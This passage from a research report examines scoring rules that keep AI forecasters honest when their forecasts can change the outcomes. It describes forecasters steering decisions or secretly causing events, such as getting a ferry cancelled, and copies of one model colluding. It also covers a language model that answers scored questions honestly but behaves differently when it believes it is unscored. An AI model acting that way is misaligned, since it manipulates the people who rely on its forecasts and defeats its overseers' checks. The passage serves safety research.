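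The proof uses an exponential rule. In a simple version, an honest forecaster expects a score of *e* to the power *Kq* (higher is better), where the designer picks *K*. The factor is 1/*K* for every forecast, so the error is the slope divided by *K*. With a slope of 0.2 and *K* = 20, the error is one point. For the ferry with a self-consistent forecast of 60%, this lowers the best report from 63.3% to 61.3%.

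The rule penalizes misreports very unevenly across questions. With *K* = 20, it penalizes a small misreport about 28 times as heavily when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half, and nearly nine million times as heavily at 90% as at 10%. Halving the permitted error to half a point raises the first ratio from 28 to almost 800. A model trained on this score would learn almost nothing about unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars when the probability is near two thirds and a few cents when it is near one half, and they prove that every rule with this degree of accuracy has the same defect.

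The rule also keeps forecasts honest without removing the incentive to change the outcome. An agent that leaves a 5% event alone expects a score of 2.7, while one that makes the event 99% certain expects about 400 million. It would be the worst scoring rule in this report for a forecaster with tools. Even without tools, the forecaster prefers the highest self-consistent forecast, so it would choose 90% in the bank example.

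With three possible outcomes, such as on time, late and cancelled, no proper scoring rule achieves this accuracy. When the slope is small, every rule still leaves some error proportional to it. Splitting the question into three yes-or-no questions doesn't help, because the sum of the three scores is also a proper scoring rule for the three outcomes.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution to the ministry's problem uses two or more forecasters. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. If a lie leads the ministry to the more predictable decision, every forecaster benefits equally, so the benefit cancels out.

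In the very bad week, suppose two forecasters both claim a 96% risk of a shortage if operations are postponed. The ministry does nothing, and both get a joint score of zero. If one of them switches to the honest 40%, and the ministry acts on the more hopeful of the two forecasts, it postpones operations. The honest forecaster's expected Brier score is then 0.24 and the liar's is 0.55, so their expected joint scores are 0.31 and −0.31. The shared lie is therefore not stable. Hudson proves that when everyone knows the true probabilities, in every stable outcome the ministry takes its preferred decision and the forecasts for that decision are honest. He also proves that any rule that treats all forecasters alike, all decisions alike and all outcomes alike must be zero-sum to achieve this.

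The way the ministry combines the forecasts matters too. If it averages ten forecasts and nine of them are 96%, one honest forecast of 40% lowers the average only to about 90%. The ministry still does nothing, and the honest forecaster gains nothing. Hudson can rule out this case only by assuming that groups of forecasters will change their forecasts together when doing so benefits them, or by having the ministry sometimes leave a forecaster out of the average at random.

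Forecasters can also agree to lie. Their scores sum to zero whether they all lie or are all honest, so zero-sum scoring gives them no reason to collude. But it also doesn't deter them if they have some other reason. Copies of one model are the most likely to share such a reason and to act on it in the same way without communicating.

The score is also relative to a baseline, with a rival's forecast in place of the market price. It works when forecasters can influence the outcome only through the ministry's decision. An agent that secretly gets the ferry cancelled makes its rivals' forecasts wrong and gains 2.91 in log score, as it would against the market. Joint scoring therefore suits forecasters without tools.

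Hudson trained small networks in an invented world with eight decisions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded them for steering the decision. Ordinary scoring produced the most accurate forecasts of the decisions actually taken, but accuracy across all eight decisions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all eight decisions and the decision-maker's results continued to improve. One version made two slightly different forecasts from the same network and scored them against each other, so a developer may not need separate models. Hudson's proofs assume that all forecasters have the same information, and he leaves open the general case, in which their information may differ.

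### Real models and theorems

Developers have applied only the methods at the top of this table to language models. They tested how well the models forecast, but none of them tested whether the models would try to influence live events.

| Method | Main requirement | Most realistic trial |
|---|---|---|
| Training on resolved questions | No leaked answers | Language models, in several projects |
| Grading the reasoning | A grader that is hard to fool | A language model |
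| Scoring unread forecasts | People who really go without the forecast | A small network with 26 fictional companies |
| Joint scoring | No collusion and no other means of influence | Small networks with eight invented decisions |
| Holding the response fixed | Updates and selection that ignore the forecast's effect | Small networks, as a comparison in Hudson's experiments |
| Scoring the error alone | Several similar events for each forecast | Simulated data |
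| Exponential rule | Yes-or-no questions and a known limit on the slope | None, theorem only |
| Payments that never reward harm | A known preference between outcomes | None, theorem only |
| Fixed pay with an audit | An auditor who knows the probability | None, theorem only |

For a predictor that only publishes forecasts, the practical choice today is to train on resolved questions and withhold a small share of live forecasts as a check for influence. Scoring the error alone seems like the best method to try first on live, repeated questions, since a harbour or a hospital could supply the matching events.

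### A system that already has aims

All of these methods change what a forecaster gains from its score. A critic could object that this is irrelevant for a system that already has another goal, such as staying in service or making its owner's bets pay off.

Much of this objection is right, and neutral scores make it stronger. All three self-consistent forecasts of the bank run have zero error, so under error-only scoring a system with the goal of making the bank fail could publish 90% without penalty. Scoring unread forecasts deters such a system a little, but the deterrent weakens as the developer withholds forecasts less often. Suppose a ferry has a 60% chance of being late if nobody reads the forecast, and the system forecasts 100%. If that forecast is hidden, the system's expected Brier score is worse by 0.16. If the program hides one forecast in a hundred, the average loss is 0.0016,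 which is too small to deter a system with any real interest in the outcome.

Armstrong and O'Rourke let their system be as intelligent as one likes, but they still assume that it maximises the reward they define. Their second design, which restricts the system to a short list of safe answers, also assumes that it maximises only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over several individually harmless answers.

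The objection is weaker where the aim came from training, because retraining with a better score can reduce it, at least in small networks. Hudson also started with networks that had already learned to steer decisions and then changed their training. Removing the reward for steering, which amounts to training on historical data, reduced the steering. Scoring two different forecasts from the same network against each other reduced it faster and further.

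Those networks could not detect that they were in training. A language model might recognise a scored question, answer it honestly and behave differently on questions it takes to be unscored. The correction would then change its behaviour on scored questions but not its aims. The model could also have acquired an aim in earlier training on other tasks, before any method in the table was applied.

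These scores are therefore better at preventing a motive to influence outcomes than at removing one, and they help most if the developer uses them before the model has forecast any event it could change. They should not reassure a developer who suspects that a model already has this motive. In that case, taking away the model's tools and limiting who acts on its forecasts will help more, because those measures work regardless of the model's aims.
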